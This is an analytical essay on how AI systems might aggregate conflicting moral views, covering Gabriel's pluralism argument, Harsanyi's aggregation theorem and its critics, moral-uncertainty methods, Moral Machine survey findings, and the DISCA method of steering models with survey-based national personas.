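Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* against building a single moral doctrine into AI. He starts from what the philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism: reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about value, and evidence and argument alone are unlikely to bring them together. Even a designer who had found the true moral theory would have to impose it on people who reject it, and doing so with a powerful technology could become a form of domination. A pooled survey persona largely avoids this problem because religious and secular respondents both contribute to it, and neither group has to accept the other's reasons.

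The claim that such a persona is accountable to the people affected is weaker. Gabriel gives three reasons to value voting: more people live under rules they have endorsed, everyone counts equally, and the vote gives the result a legitimacy that a good argument alone cannot. A representative survey also counts people equally, but its respondents don't endorse any rules by answering it. The people who told the World Values Survey how religious they are did not agree to let a car act on their answers, and they cannot vote to replace the car's policy.

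Gabriel also considers aligning AI with the principles of justice that a society already accepts. In the United States, for example, critics have argued that algorithms that recommend parole decisions depart from ideas of fairness basic to the criminal justice system. This is a good argument for local standards, but it supports a pooled persona only indirectly, because the critics appealed to public principles rather than average opinion.

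### What a majority's report cannot justify

People can be mistaken about what is right, so a record of what they believe does not show what a system ought to do. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted many serious injustices, and warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. Dao-Sy and colleagues, who designed DISCA, likewise write under the heading "Alignment is not legitimacy" that their scores do not show that a majority preference ought to govern a decision. They want normative review and the people affected to determine when reported preferences should shape an action. They also advise against using DISCA for decisions about individuals in areas such as health care and hiring.

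National averages can also hide minorities. Suppose a religious minority makes up 10 percent of every age cohort. Its answers shift each cohort's average slightly, but if no average crosses a cut-off that determines DISCA's wording, the prompts are the same as they would be without the minority. A population-wide anchor does not help, because it pools the same answers again.

Even groups that have a persona can lose. When Dao-Sy and colleagues examined two Qwen2.5 models, at least one of the four personas had negative utility, by the method's own measure, in 51.4 percent of scenarios on one model and 53.3 percent on the other. These figures come from synthetic prompts and do not measure harm to real groups, but they show that many losses remain despite the method's penalty for them.

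Surveys record prejudice as well as considered moral views. A model that matches a country perfectly on MultiTP also reproduces any preference that country's respondents reported for sparing people of high status. A designer could screen out such answers first, but that requires a standard for deciding which answers are prejudiced. If the standard is the same for every country, the designer has in effect added a universal anchor.

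### Limits that do not depend on local opinion

Gabriel gives three reasons domestic principles may not be enough for AI. Some societies widely support practices that are oppressive or harmful, and only a naive relativist would accept that support as a reason to let AI assist with them. Decent groups with different moral outlooks also come into conflict, which the psychologist Joshua Greene calls "the tragedy of commonsense morality". Finally, AI may be difficult to divide into national versions. Similarly, governments have changed how people use the Internet in different places, but its design and protocols still matter everywhere.

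The last reason is weak against persona panels, since a designer can change the prompts for each country without changing the model. The reason about conflict supports shared rules for decisions that cross borders, but not necessarily a shared doctrine for a car that never leaves Brazil. The first reason is the strongest, though it depends on choosing the right doctrine. A universal anchor treats people in different countries more alike, so a wrong doctrine would apply the same error to all of them.

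Utilitarianism is an obvious candidate for a universal anchor because it is meant to apply to everyone. Its most disputed part is adding up well-being across people. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for doing this.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem concerns prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, present, it has these premises:

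- **Individual rationality:** what is better or worse for each person follows the axioms of expected utility theory. Any two prospects are comparable, the ranking is transitive, mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison doesn't change it, and no outcome is infinitely better than another.
- **Moral rationality:** what is morally better or worse follows the same axioms.
- **Ex-Ante Pareto:** if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

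The axioms make it possible to give each outcome a utility number so that one prospect is better than another exactly when its average utility, weighted by probability, is higher. The conclusion is that moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the utility of person i, and every weight wᵢ is positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive the result for two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. For each of them, a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0. An apple has utility a for Ann, and a strawberry has utility s for Bob. On the moral scale, the outcome where both get coconuts has value 0, and the outcome where both get bananas has value 1.

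Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has a half chance of an apple either way, and Bob has a half chance of a strawberry either way. By Ex-Ante Pareto, the two tosses are therefore equally good, and so their expected moral values are equal:

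½ W(apple, strawberry) + ½ · 0 = ½ W(apple, coconut) + ½ W(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides shows that the value of giving both people their fruit is the sum of the values of giving it to each alone. When Bob has a coconut in every outcome, moral value must follow what is good for Ann, so W(apple, coconut) equals a times a weight w, where w is the moral value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. The same reasoning for Bob gives s times a weight v, so the total is wa + vs.

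Someone who cares about equality might object to the comparison of the coin tosses. Ann and Bob win or lose together in the first toss, while one of them always loses in the second, so the first might seem better even though it is no better for either person in advance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but reject it for risky prospects, which blocks the proof at this step.

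### Why the theorem may not prove utilitarianism

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but called the result "primarily a representation theorem". The utilities in the theorem represent how a person ranks risky prospects. The premises don't connect these utilities to amounts of well-being, which a utilitarian wants to add up.

The gap matters when well-being is unequal. Suppose two people can have 5 units of well-being each, or one can have 10 and the other 0. If utility is proportional to well-being, the two outcomes are equally good, as utilitarianism implies. If utility is the square root of well-being, total utility is 4.47 in the first outcome and 3.16 in the second, so the equal outcome is better. This view is a form of prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Both views satisfy Harsanyi's premises.

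John Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, raised the related objection that even the sum is a matter of convention. The premises fix only how people and morality rank prospects, and many sets of numbers can represent the same rankings. For instance, replacing each utility u with eᵘ changes nobody's ranking but turns the formula for moral value into a product. The additive form by itself therefore has no moral significance.

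Defenders of Harsanyi have to connect utility with well-being. One way is to assume that a prospect is better for a person exactly when its expected well-being is higher. Utility then rises in proportion to well-being, and utilitarianism follows once everyone has equal weight. But the assumption implies that an even gamble between doubling and losing all their well-being is as good for someone as keeping what they have, which few people find plausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest defending the assumption indirectly, by arguing that the theorem and a principle of impartiality together require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and that neutrality is the least arbitrary choice.

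Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017) by denying that well-being has a precise quantity of its own. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare her approach to a warehouse worker who can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, though "twice as big" could refer to side length, surface or volume. If amounts of well-being are similarly vague, we may define them by the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem. Utilitarianism is then true, but partly because of how we chose to measure well-being.

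Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, avoid this kind of stipulation. They imagine an observer who already ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total well-being, as the classical utilitarians did, and assume that this ranking extends to risky prospects in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They prove, under some technical assumptions, that the observer's measures of well-being must be utilities of the kind Harsanyi used. Anyone else who meets his conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the same measures. They present this as an answer to Sen, not as an independent proof of utilitarianism, and acknowledge that the weights need not be equal.

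None of these replies supports averaging the personas on a panel. Harsanyi's theorem adds up what is good for each person, while a persona's decision gap reflects a judgement about whom the car should spare. A persona that favours the boy is not better off when he survives. The theorem can support a utilitarian verdict about a crash, but it gives no reason to reach that verdict by mixing a utilitarian persona with three others.

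### The separateness of persons, and human rights

Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. Someone who has a painful operation to enjoy better health later both suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society, where one person may bear a loss so that another gains, and get nothing in return.

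Under Harsanyi's premises, large enough gains to others can still outweigh any finite loss to one person, because individuals' good is summed. Ex-Ante Pareto makes moral value depend only on what is good for individuals, and Harsanyi meant it to exclude the supposed interests of a state above them, but it doesn't rule out this trade. Prioritarianism makes the trade harder to justify when the loser is badly off, but still allows it.

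Human rights are meant to block these trades. Gabriel describes rights as claims that individuals hold against collectives and that resist aggregation. An average of four decision gaps cannot enforce such a claim, because the other three personas can outweigh the one that represents human rights. To set a real limit, a designer has to apply the rule outside the panel, by excluding an option or a reason before the formula combines the gaps. The same is true of any doctrine whose supporters want a limit that local opinion cannot override. Their argument supports a constraint on the panel more than an anchor persona within it.

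Human rights are more widely accepted than utilitarianism but give an AI system less guidance. According to Gabriel, theorists have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Negative rights, such as protection from violence, have broad support but rule out only certain actions. Positive rights to goods such as food and health care would guide a system more fully, but fewer people agree on them. Human rights also mainly concern relations between states and individuals, so it is unclear how they apply to a machine. Utilitarianism can rank any two options once their effects on well-being are known, but many people reject it.

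Gabriel also gives a technical reason to favour utilitarianism. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward, just as utilitarianism aims to maximise well-being, and it may be hard to guarantee that a system trained this way respects rights. This is a serious concern for systems that plan long sequences of actions. It matters less for a panel choosing between two options, because a short program can enforce a simple rule before any averaging.

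### Agreement for different reasons

An overlapping consensus, an idea Gabriel takes from Rawls, is an agreement on principles that people accept for different reasons. One person might support a right to life because she believes God made human life sacred, another because protecting it promotes welfare. They need to agree only on principles for a particular subject, such as AI, and can keep their different moral doctrines, so those principles could serve as a universal anchor.

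An overlapping consensus may not exist, whereas any set of numerical answers has an average, even if the people who gave them agree on nothing. Gabriel looks for a consensus in human rights and in published codes of AI ethics. A 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues compared 84 documents and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy.

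This agreement may be largely in wording. The same review found that the documents differed on what the principles mean, whom they concern and how to implement them. Two people can both demand fairness when one means only unbiased procedures and the other also cares about who benefits. Companies and industry bodies wrote the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature. A real consensus would have to include people from many cultures, give concrete guidance and keep its support once people had seen it in practice.

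He also considers asking which principles people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. He thinks they might reject large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose. This method can provide grounds for criticising a prejudice that everyone in a society shares, which an actual consensus cannot. But it relies on a designer's judgement about what imaginary people would choose.

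### Giving a doctrine a weight

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is right can give each theory a weight equal to its credence, which is the designer's estimate of the probability that it is true. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, compare several ways of using these weights. In their example, a diner called Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry:

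| Theory | Credence | Permissible meals |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts too | 30% | linguine |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | linguine or curry |

Kira eats the pie if she follows her most credible theory, and the linguine if she chooses the meal most likely to be permissible, which has a 50 percent chance. Neither method accounts for how much is at stake. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, instead defend maximising expected choiceworthiness, which multiplies each theory's score for an option by the theory's credence and adds the results. Kira would then probably eat the curry, because much more than her pleasure is at stake under the theories on which the other meals are wrong.

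This method needs a common scale for the theories' scores, just as averaging needs one for the personas' gaps. It can also lead to fanaticism, where a theory with a tiny credence determines the decision because it assigns enormous stakes. A theory that makes a right absolute by giving violations an infinite score would regain the veto that weighting was supposed to remove.

Newberry and Ord propose a moral parliament instead. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates can bargain and trade votes before they choose. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates believe that the winner will be drawn by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to compromise with small groups. Exaggerating a theory's stakes does not give it more delegates. On the dinner question, the parliament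 would probably also choose the curry, which no delegate strongly objects to.

The parliament's decisions are less consistent, however. If it votes on pairs of options separately, it can produce a cycle, as majority voting can. If it decides each issue on its own, it can make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. Deciding everything at once would avoid this but is impractical. Newberry and Ord also admit that the parliament's rules are not yet fully specified.

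Credences don't solve Gabriel's political problem either, because people who hold different credences have no reason to accept the designer's. An anchor persona's weight is even harder to justify. A utilitarian persona on a panel of four gets a weight of one quarter because of the panel's size, not because anyone thinks utilitarianism has a 25 percent chance of being true.

### A majority that prefers high status

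Suppose a car must hit either an executive or a homeless man, and most people in the country would spare the executive. In this invented case, the three age cohorts have decision gaps of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in the executive's favour. The decision temperature is 0.5, as before. For the rows on moral uncertainty, the designer gives 60 percent credence to following the local majority, 25 percent to a human-rights view that permits only a coin toss, and 15 percent to a utilitarian view that ranks the two choices equally.

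| Position | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Population-wide anchor, gap 0.4 | Spares the executive with probability 0.69 |
| Utilitarian anchor, gap 0 | Spares the executive with probability 0.65 |
| Human-rights anchor, gap 0 | Spares the executive with probability 0.65 |
| Human rights as a limit on the panel | Tosses a coin |
| Overlapping consensus | Tosses a coin if the majority also accepts equal treatment as a principle |
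| Most credible theory | Spares the executive |
| Option most likely to be permissible | Spares the executive |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Depends on the stakes |
| Moral parliament | Spares the executive unless the delegates make a deal |

The two universal anchors barely change the outcome, and they don't change it at all if the car always takes the more probable option. To cancel the cohorts' preference, the fourth persona would need a gap of −1.2, which means strongly favouring the homeless man rather than treating people equally.

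The human-rights limit, by contrast, rules out status as a reason. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants its rights without distinction by property, birth or other status. It has no rule for which of two people to save when a car can save only one, so a coin toss is one way to respect the limit, but the limit doesn't require it.

A utilitarian persona is indifferent only if both men would have equally good remaining lives and their survival would benefit others equally. If the homeless man has a shorter life expectancy, utilitarianism can favour the executive. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine which man to favour. Suppose survival would raise the executive's lifetime well-being from 60 to 80 and the homeless man's from 20 to 40. Adding their well-being with equal weights gives a tie. Adding the square roots of their well-being favours the homeless man, whose gain is then 1.85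 against the executive's 1.20. Giving the executive twice the weight in the plain sum favours the executive. The theorem's premises allow this unequal weighting, and only a separate principle of impartiality rules it out.

An overlapping consensus depends on the principles the majority accepts, which may differ from its members' answers to a crash dilemma. Some might believe that all lives are sacred and others that the law must treat citizens equally, even though both groups chose the executive. If the majority also rejects equal treatment as a principle, there is no consensus to apply, and the designer needs a vote or another procedure.

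Under expected choiceworthiness, the coin toss wins if choosing by status is more than 2.4 times (60 divided by 25) as bad under the human-rights view as tossing a coin is under the majority view. In the parliament, the 60 delegates for the majority view can win this vote alone, but they expect a lottery, so they have a reason to bargain. They might give up the preference for status in return for support on a dilemma that matters more to them, such as whether to save five people or one. The utilitarian delegates don't care about the status question and would trade their votes on it for little in return.

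## What surveys show about a shared moral target

Building a population-wide anchor requires knowing how that population would choose. A universal anchor is easier to defend if its doctrine agrees with judgements that people already share. The largest body of evidence on both points comes from the Moral Machine, an online game that Awad and colleagues launched in June 2016. By December 2017, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions in it.

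The game varied nine attributes. Six describe the characters and reappear in MultiTP: species, number, gender, age, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car stays on course or swerves, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two on each character attribute and one random, and the site randomized the other three attributes in every dilemma. Children were therefore as likely to be jaywalking as elderly people, so the researchers could estimate the effect of age separately from the effect of breaking the law.

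### Which preferences people share

Worldwide, people most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Awad and colleagues suggest that discussions of a universal machine ethics could build on these three preferences. Preferences for sparing women, fit people, and people of high status were weaker but clear. In the accepted manuscript, they add that the preferences for sparing pedestrians and for staying on course seem too weak to matter much for policy.

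The results for single characters are less comfortable. Respondents most often spared a baby in a stroller, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They spared a criminal less often than a dog, and a cat least often.

About 493,000 respondents also described their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. Men and women both tended to spare women, though women did so more strongly. If the personas in a panel of age cohorts behave like the respondents, the cohorts will usually lean the same way on a single attribute, so a persona that pools them can change the strength of the panel's answer but rarely its direction. Cohorts could still disagree about a mixed case, such as one child against two adults, where the answer depends on how much each attribute counts.

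### Three clusters of countries

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, put the nine effects on a common scale, and grouped countries whose profiles were close together. Three clusters emerged:

| Cluster | Main members | Distinctive preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Less extreme than the other two on age |
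| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | Weaker preference for the young and for high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, high status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

Only the weak preference for sparing pedestrians and the moderate preference for sparing people who cross legally were about equally strong in all three clusters. The clusters stayed much the same when the researchers kept only people who had judged the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so language is unlikely to be the cause. Spain is in the Western cluster, separate from Spanish-speaking Latin America.

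The further a country's culture was from that of the United States, as measured with the World Values Survey, the further its Moral Machine preferences tended to be from American ones (rank correlation 0.49 across 72 countries). Anyone who writes personas from that survey and tests them on crash dilemmas relies on a link of this kind, but it leaves most of the variation between countries unexplained.

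### Whose average is the global one

The respondents chose to play, and they do not resemble the world's population. Most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties, and only 27 percent of those who gave their details were women. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as definitive. They reweighted the American respondents to match census data on gender, age, income and education, and the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small effect concerning passengers and pedestrians. This check supports the American results, but it does not show that young internet users in Indonesia or Nigeria answer as their neighbours would.

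A global average also depends on how much weight each country gets. The 130 countries had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. Awad and colleagues describe no weighting by country for their worldwide estimates, so a country's influence depends on how often its people played. But in the cluster analysis, every country counts equally. A country with 101 respondents who each finished one session contributes only about 200 answers on age, so its profile is much noisier than a large country's.

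An invented example shows how much the weights can matter:

| Country | Respondents | Population | Effect of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400,000 | 100 million | 0.6 |
| B | 40,000 | 1 billion | 0.3 |
| C | 10,000 | 10 million | 0.5 |

The average effect is 0.57 if each respondent counts equally, 0.47 if each country counts equally, and 0.33 if countries are weighted by population. All three averages favour the young, so a car that always follows the majority would behave the same way under each, but a system that aims to match the strength of the preference would have three different targets. For an attribute on which countries lean in opposite directions, the choice of weights could change which side the average favours.

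Weighting countries by population can magnify the sampling problem, even though it may look like the most democratic choice. The site offered ten languages, which did not include Hindi, Bengali or Indonesian. Population weights would therefore give great influence to countries where only an unusual minority could comfortably play.

### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway railway car will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who had judged all three versions, including only countries with at least 200 such respondents.

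| Case | How the one person dies | Average endorsement across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | A bystander diverts the car to a side track where one person stands | 81% |
| Loop | The side track leads back to the five, and the one person's body stops the car | 72% |
| Footbridge | A bystander pushes a large person off a bridge to stop the car | 51% |

In Switch, the death is a side effect of saving the five. In Footbridge, it is the means of saving them, and the bystander has to use force against the victim. In Loop, the bystander doesn't have to use force, and people find it hard to say whether the death is intended.

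Respondents in each of the 42 countries endorsed the sacrifice most often in Switch, less often in Loop and least often in Footbridge. The earlier Many Labs 2 project found a statistically significant gap between Switch and Loop in only 11 of its 19 countries, but its national samples were much smaller. Awad and colleagues conclude that basic features of human thinking explain the ranking better than local norms do.

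Endorsement varied considerably between countries. Americans accepted the sacrifices much more often than Chinese or Japanese respondents, but the United States is near the top of the Western range, and China and Japan are near the bottom of the Eastern one. Comparing only these countries therefore exaggerates the difference between East and West. The drop in endorsement from Loop to Footbridge also varied between countries, even among those with large samples, whereas the drop from Switch to Loop looked more uniform as samples grew.

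Endorsement was higher in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily leave old relationships and form new ones. The correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.67, and Asian countries accounted for most of the pattern. Awad and colleagues suggest that this is because people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, and losing friends is worse where friends are hard to replace. If this is right, some respondents may be reporting the view that is safe to hold. The researchers also acknowledge that social pressure could change what people really believe, and we cannot tell from the answers alone which is happening.

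This sample was skewed too. Of the roughly 20,000 people who answered questions about themselves, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were younger than 32 and 73 percent had been to college. They also leaned left and secular. The shared ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages because it appeared in every country, but the volunteers were similar in all of those countries.

### Sparing more lives as a universal anchor

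"Spare more lives" has better support as a common principle than most alternatives. It is among the three strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, and most respondents to Switch accept it even when it requires someone to act. But Awad and colleagues found that the preference for sparing more lives was weaker in collectivistic cultures than in individualistic ones, and they call this difference a possible obstacle to a universal machine ethics.

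The trolley results show a more basic limit. All three cases trade five lives for one, so a persona that only counts lives gives the same answer each time, while human respondents do not. Crash dilemmas do not test for this difference because the car never uses anyone's body to save the others. Strong support for sparing the larger group in a crash is therefore weak evidence that people would accept the same rule when saving lives means using someone's body.

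A utilitarian anchor persona also has the most influence where people are most divided. Suppose it favours saving the five by a decision gap of 1.0 and is added to three cohort personas that match the average respondent in each case. At a decision temperature of 0.5, averaging the four gaps raises the probability of sacrificing the one person from 0.81 to 0.83 in Switch, and from 0.51 to 0.63 in Footbridge. The anchor therefore has little effect in Switch, the only one of the two cases where the designer can cite wide agreement. In a country where only 40 percent would push the victim in Footbridge, the anchor raises the probability to 0.55 and reverses the decision.

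### A vote learned from 1.3 million people

Surveys can be used to build a decision procedure as well as to test an anchor. The system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, whose averaging Feffer and colleagues criticised, turns Moral Machine answers directly into a decision procedure in four steps, without personas or doctrine.

Each person made about 14 choices between two outcomes, on average. Twenty-three numbers describe each outcome: how many characters of each of 20 types are affected, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

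**Modelling each person.** The preference vector of person i, βᵢ, has one weight for each of these numbers. Multiplying the weights by the numbers that describe an outcome, and adding the results, gives that person's average utility for it. Random variation around this average allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that person i prefers outcome x to outcome z is then

P(x over z) = Φ(βᵢ · (x − z))

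where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. The system picks the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable.

**Summarising.** A car about to crash has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so the system averages the weights in advance:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N

**Voting.** When a dilemma arises, the car chooses the outcome with the highest average utility under β̄. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that many standard voting rules, including plurality and the Borda count, would also select this outcome if applied to the preferences that the summary model implies. The vote takes place only if technical measures can't avoid the dilemma and legal constraints don't settle it.

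In the proof, reasonable rules give mostly the same answer because averaging has already replaced a population with conflicting priorities by a single set of weights plus random noise. But the averaging can itself decide the outcome. Suppose two people each favour saving two adults over a child by a utility difference of 0.8, and a third favours saving the child by 2.0. Their probabilities of choosing the adults are 0.79, 0.79 and 0.02. The mean is 0.53, so a vote among models of the three people would save the adults. The average of the utility differences is −0.13, so a single model built from that average would save the child.

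Such conflicts were rare in the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choice with the Borda winner among the individual models in 3,000 test cases. The two agreed 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. These figures show how closely the summary matches the individual models. They do not show that the system predicts what people would choose, because the summary and the individual models rely on the same estimated weights.

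Those weights are uncertain because each person gave only about 14 answers, and many sets of 23 weights can fit the same answers. In a simulation with simpler dilemmas and 20 voters, the models identified the right collective winner 84.3 percent of the time after 30 answers per voter, and 92.4 percent after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across people, and they point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that individuals' weights come from a common distribution. In a related project on distributing donated food, many of the few dozen participants answered up to 100 questions, and their models predicted individual choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy. Asking a small group of informed people many questions may therefore reveal more about each person's priorities than asking a million visitors 14 questions each.

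### Whether the questions create the preferences

The Moral Machine made people choose which of two groups a self-driving car should spare, with no option to treat the groups equally. Bigman and Gray object to this format. When they added that option, people overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore gender, age and status.

The randomised design partly addresses the objection. A respondent who cared only about equality could have chosen at random or followed a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight, which Awad and colleagues mention as a possible strategy. Neither approach would favour the young, because the site also randomised which group was in the car's path. If everyone had answered this way, the age effect would have been near zero, far below the observed 0.49.

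But people who would rather toss a coin can still favor one side when they have to choose. If everyone preferred the coin toss, and 74.5 percent picked the younger person when it was unavailable, the age effect would again be 0.49. The Moral Machine results could therefore come from a public that unanimously wants equal treatment or from one that firmly rejects it. Surveying more people would not show which, because respondents could not choose the coin toss.

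The objection matters most for age, gender and status. A person who believes everyone counts equally can still prefer saving five people to saving one, so "spare more lives" is easier to defend as a shared principle than "spare the young", even though both preferences are strong in the data. The voting system has the same problem, as does a persona panel that can only answer A or B. A designer who thinks the public may want equal treatment has to offer it as an option, both to the people surveyed and to the system.

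### Everyday dilemmas and divided opinion

Crash dilemmas are very unlike the situations in which most people ask a language model for moral advice. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and others judge who was in the wrong. One dilemma is whether a parent of two may refuse to pay for a brother's graduate degree. They had a language model rewrite the posts because models might have memorised the originals or might favour the narrator. They kept 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements.

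They asked ten models, all from early 2025 or before, to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, and compared the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts with people's. The shares were close when at least 90 percent of commenters agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the average difference was about 34 percentage points for the GPT models and 30 for a council that pooled the answers of several models. Even the better models often gave mostly one verdict where people were split.

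This pattern is partly due to the measure. Like the misalignment score, it penalises a model for always siding with the majority. Such a model is off by 5 points when 95 percent of people agree and by 45 when 55 percent do. The dataset has almost equal numbers of dilemmas in five bands of agreement, from 50–60 percent to 90–100 percent. If the dilemmas are spread evenly within the bands, always siding with the majority gives an average error of about 25 points, and so does tossing a coin. The GPT models also averaged about 25, and the council averaged 22. Their overall scores are therefore unimpressive, but their errors on divided dilemmas do not show that they chose the wrong side.

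Demographic personas did not help much. Giving the model a sampled age and gender left an average error of 29 points, and giving it traits inferred from commenters' posting histories left 27. Profiles of moral values worked far better. Russo and colleagues estimated how often people appeal to each of 60 values, such as autonomy or loyalty, when they discuss a given topic. For each answer, they drew a different profile from these frequencies and told the model to judge by it. The average error fell to 8 points, and to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. On 300 new dilemmas it was 11 points, compared with 24 for the council.

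The profiles also broadened the range of values in the models' explanations. The share made up by just ten values fell from 81.6 percent to 51.3 percent, compared with 35.2 percent for the ten most common values in people's own explanations. This suggests that a panel represents disagreement better when its members differ in what they value than when they differ only in age or gender. It is also a reason to distrust the model's default as an anchor, since the default is closest to people on questions where they already agree. However, the evidence comes from one English-language forum, and Russo and colleagues caution that it probably reflects Anglo-American norms.

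### What a survey can settle

Survey data can refute claims that a moral preference is universal, and they can show whether groups disagree about which option is better or only about how strongly they prefer it. They are less reliable as a fixed target because answers change. Awad and colleagues cite research showing that acceptance of Footbridge-type sacrifices has risen over recent decades, reaching about 45 to 60 percent among people born after 1990. A population-wide anchor built from old answers could therefore misrepresent people's current views.

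The Moral Machine recorded opinions about self-driving cars before such cars had faced these dilemmas on the road, and Awad and colleagues expect that preferences could also change once people die as a result. The game told respondents exactly who each character was and who would die, but a real car might mistake a short adult for a child, or swerve to save someone who would have survived anyway. People who would spare someone they know is a child may not want a car to act on a 60 percent chance that it has seen one.

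Some of the prejudice in survey answers may have economic causes. Awad and colleagues found a stronger preference for sparing high-status people in countries with greater economic inequality. They suggest that daily contact with inequality may shape people's moral preferences, or that a society's egalitarian norms may influence both the inequality and the preferences. Either way, the answers partly reflect existing social conditions. An anchor that copies them would give poorer people less protection in the countries where they are already worse off.

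## Experiments that steer a model with a panel of national personas

Surveys can supply a moral target for each country, but a panel of personas is useful only if it moves a model's answers toward that target. The most detailed test of this is DISCA, which steers an unchanged model with four survey-based personas per country. In the first versions of their paper, from May 2026, Dao-Sy and colleagues described disagreement among a country's personas as the main steering signal. For the current version, written for NeurIPS 2026, they switched off parts of the method one at a time, and they now credit most of the gain to two simple averages, one over the four personas and one over the system's earlier decisions.

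### From survey answers to ten readings

DISCA describes each country on ten dimensions from the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey: religiosity, goals for raising children, acceptance of morally contested acts, trust in strangers, political participation, national pride, happiness, gender equality, materialism, and tolerance of people unlike oneself. Each dimension is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and divided into four equal ranges, and a group's average is replaced by the phrase for the range it falls in. On religiosity, for example, the persona is moderately religious from 0.50 to 0.75 and deeply religious from 0.75 up. A score of 0.74 therefore produces the same prompt as 0.51 but a different one from 0.76.

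Three personas represent people under 36, people aged 36 to 55, and people over 55. The fourth pools all ages and is the population-wide anchor. The researchers write the prompts and dilemmas in a language of the country, and only the answer letters A and B stay in English.

The model answers each dilemma without a persona and as each of the four personas, in both option orders, which makes ten readings. Models produce larger raw gaps on species and gender, so the researchers divide each raw gap by 4.0 for species, 3.5 for gender and 1.5 for the other four attributes. They then combine the gaps from the two orders into one gap for each prompt.

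The result is a base gap, g₀, and four persona gaps, g₁ to g₄. The average of the persona gaps is

m = (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) / 4

A simpler system could stop here and use m as its consensus target. DISCA adds four more steps.

### A search that penalises losses

To look for a compromise that no persona strongly rejects, DISCA draws 64 random shifts around the average. Each shift e comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the four persona gaps or 0.3, whichever is larger. The candidate answer is then m + e, and persona i's gain from it is

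Gᵢ = |g₀ − gᵢ| − |m + e − gᵢ|

The gain is positive if the candidate is closer than the base gap to the persona's own gap, and negative if it is further away. DISCA also computes a gain for the average, Gₘ = |g₀ − m| − |e|.

A value function, v, then makes losses count more than gains:

v(z) = z^0.88 if z is zero or more

v(z) = −2.25 × (−z)^0.88 if z is negative

The function comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. It counts a loss 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the function's parameters from people's choices between gambles, so the parameters don't necessarily apply to a moral disagreement between age groups.

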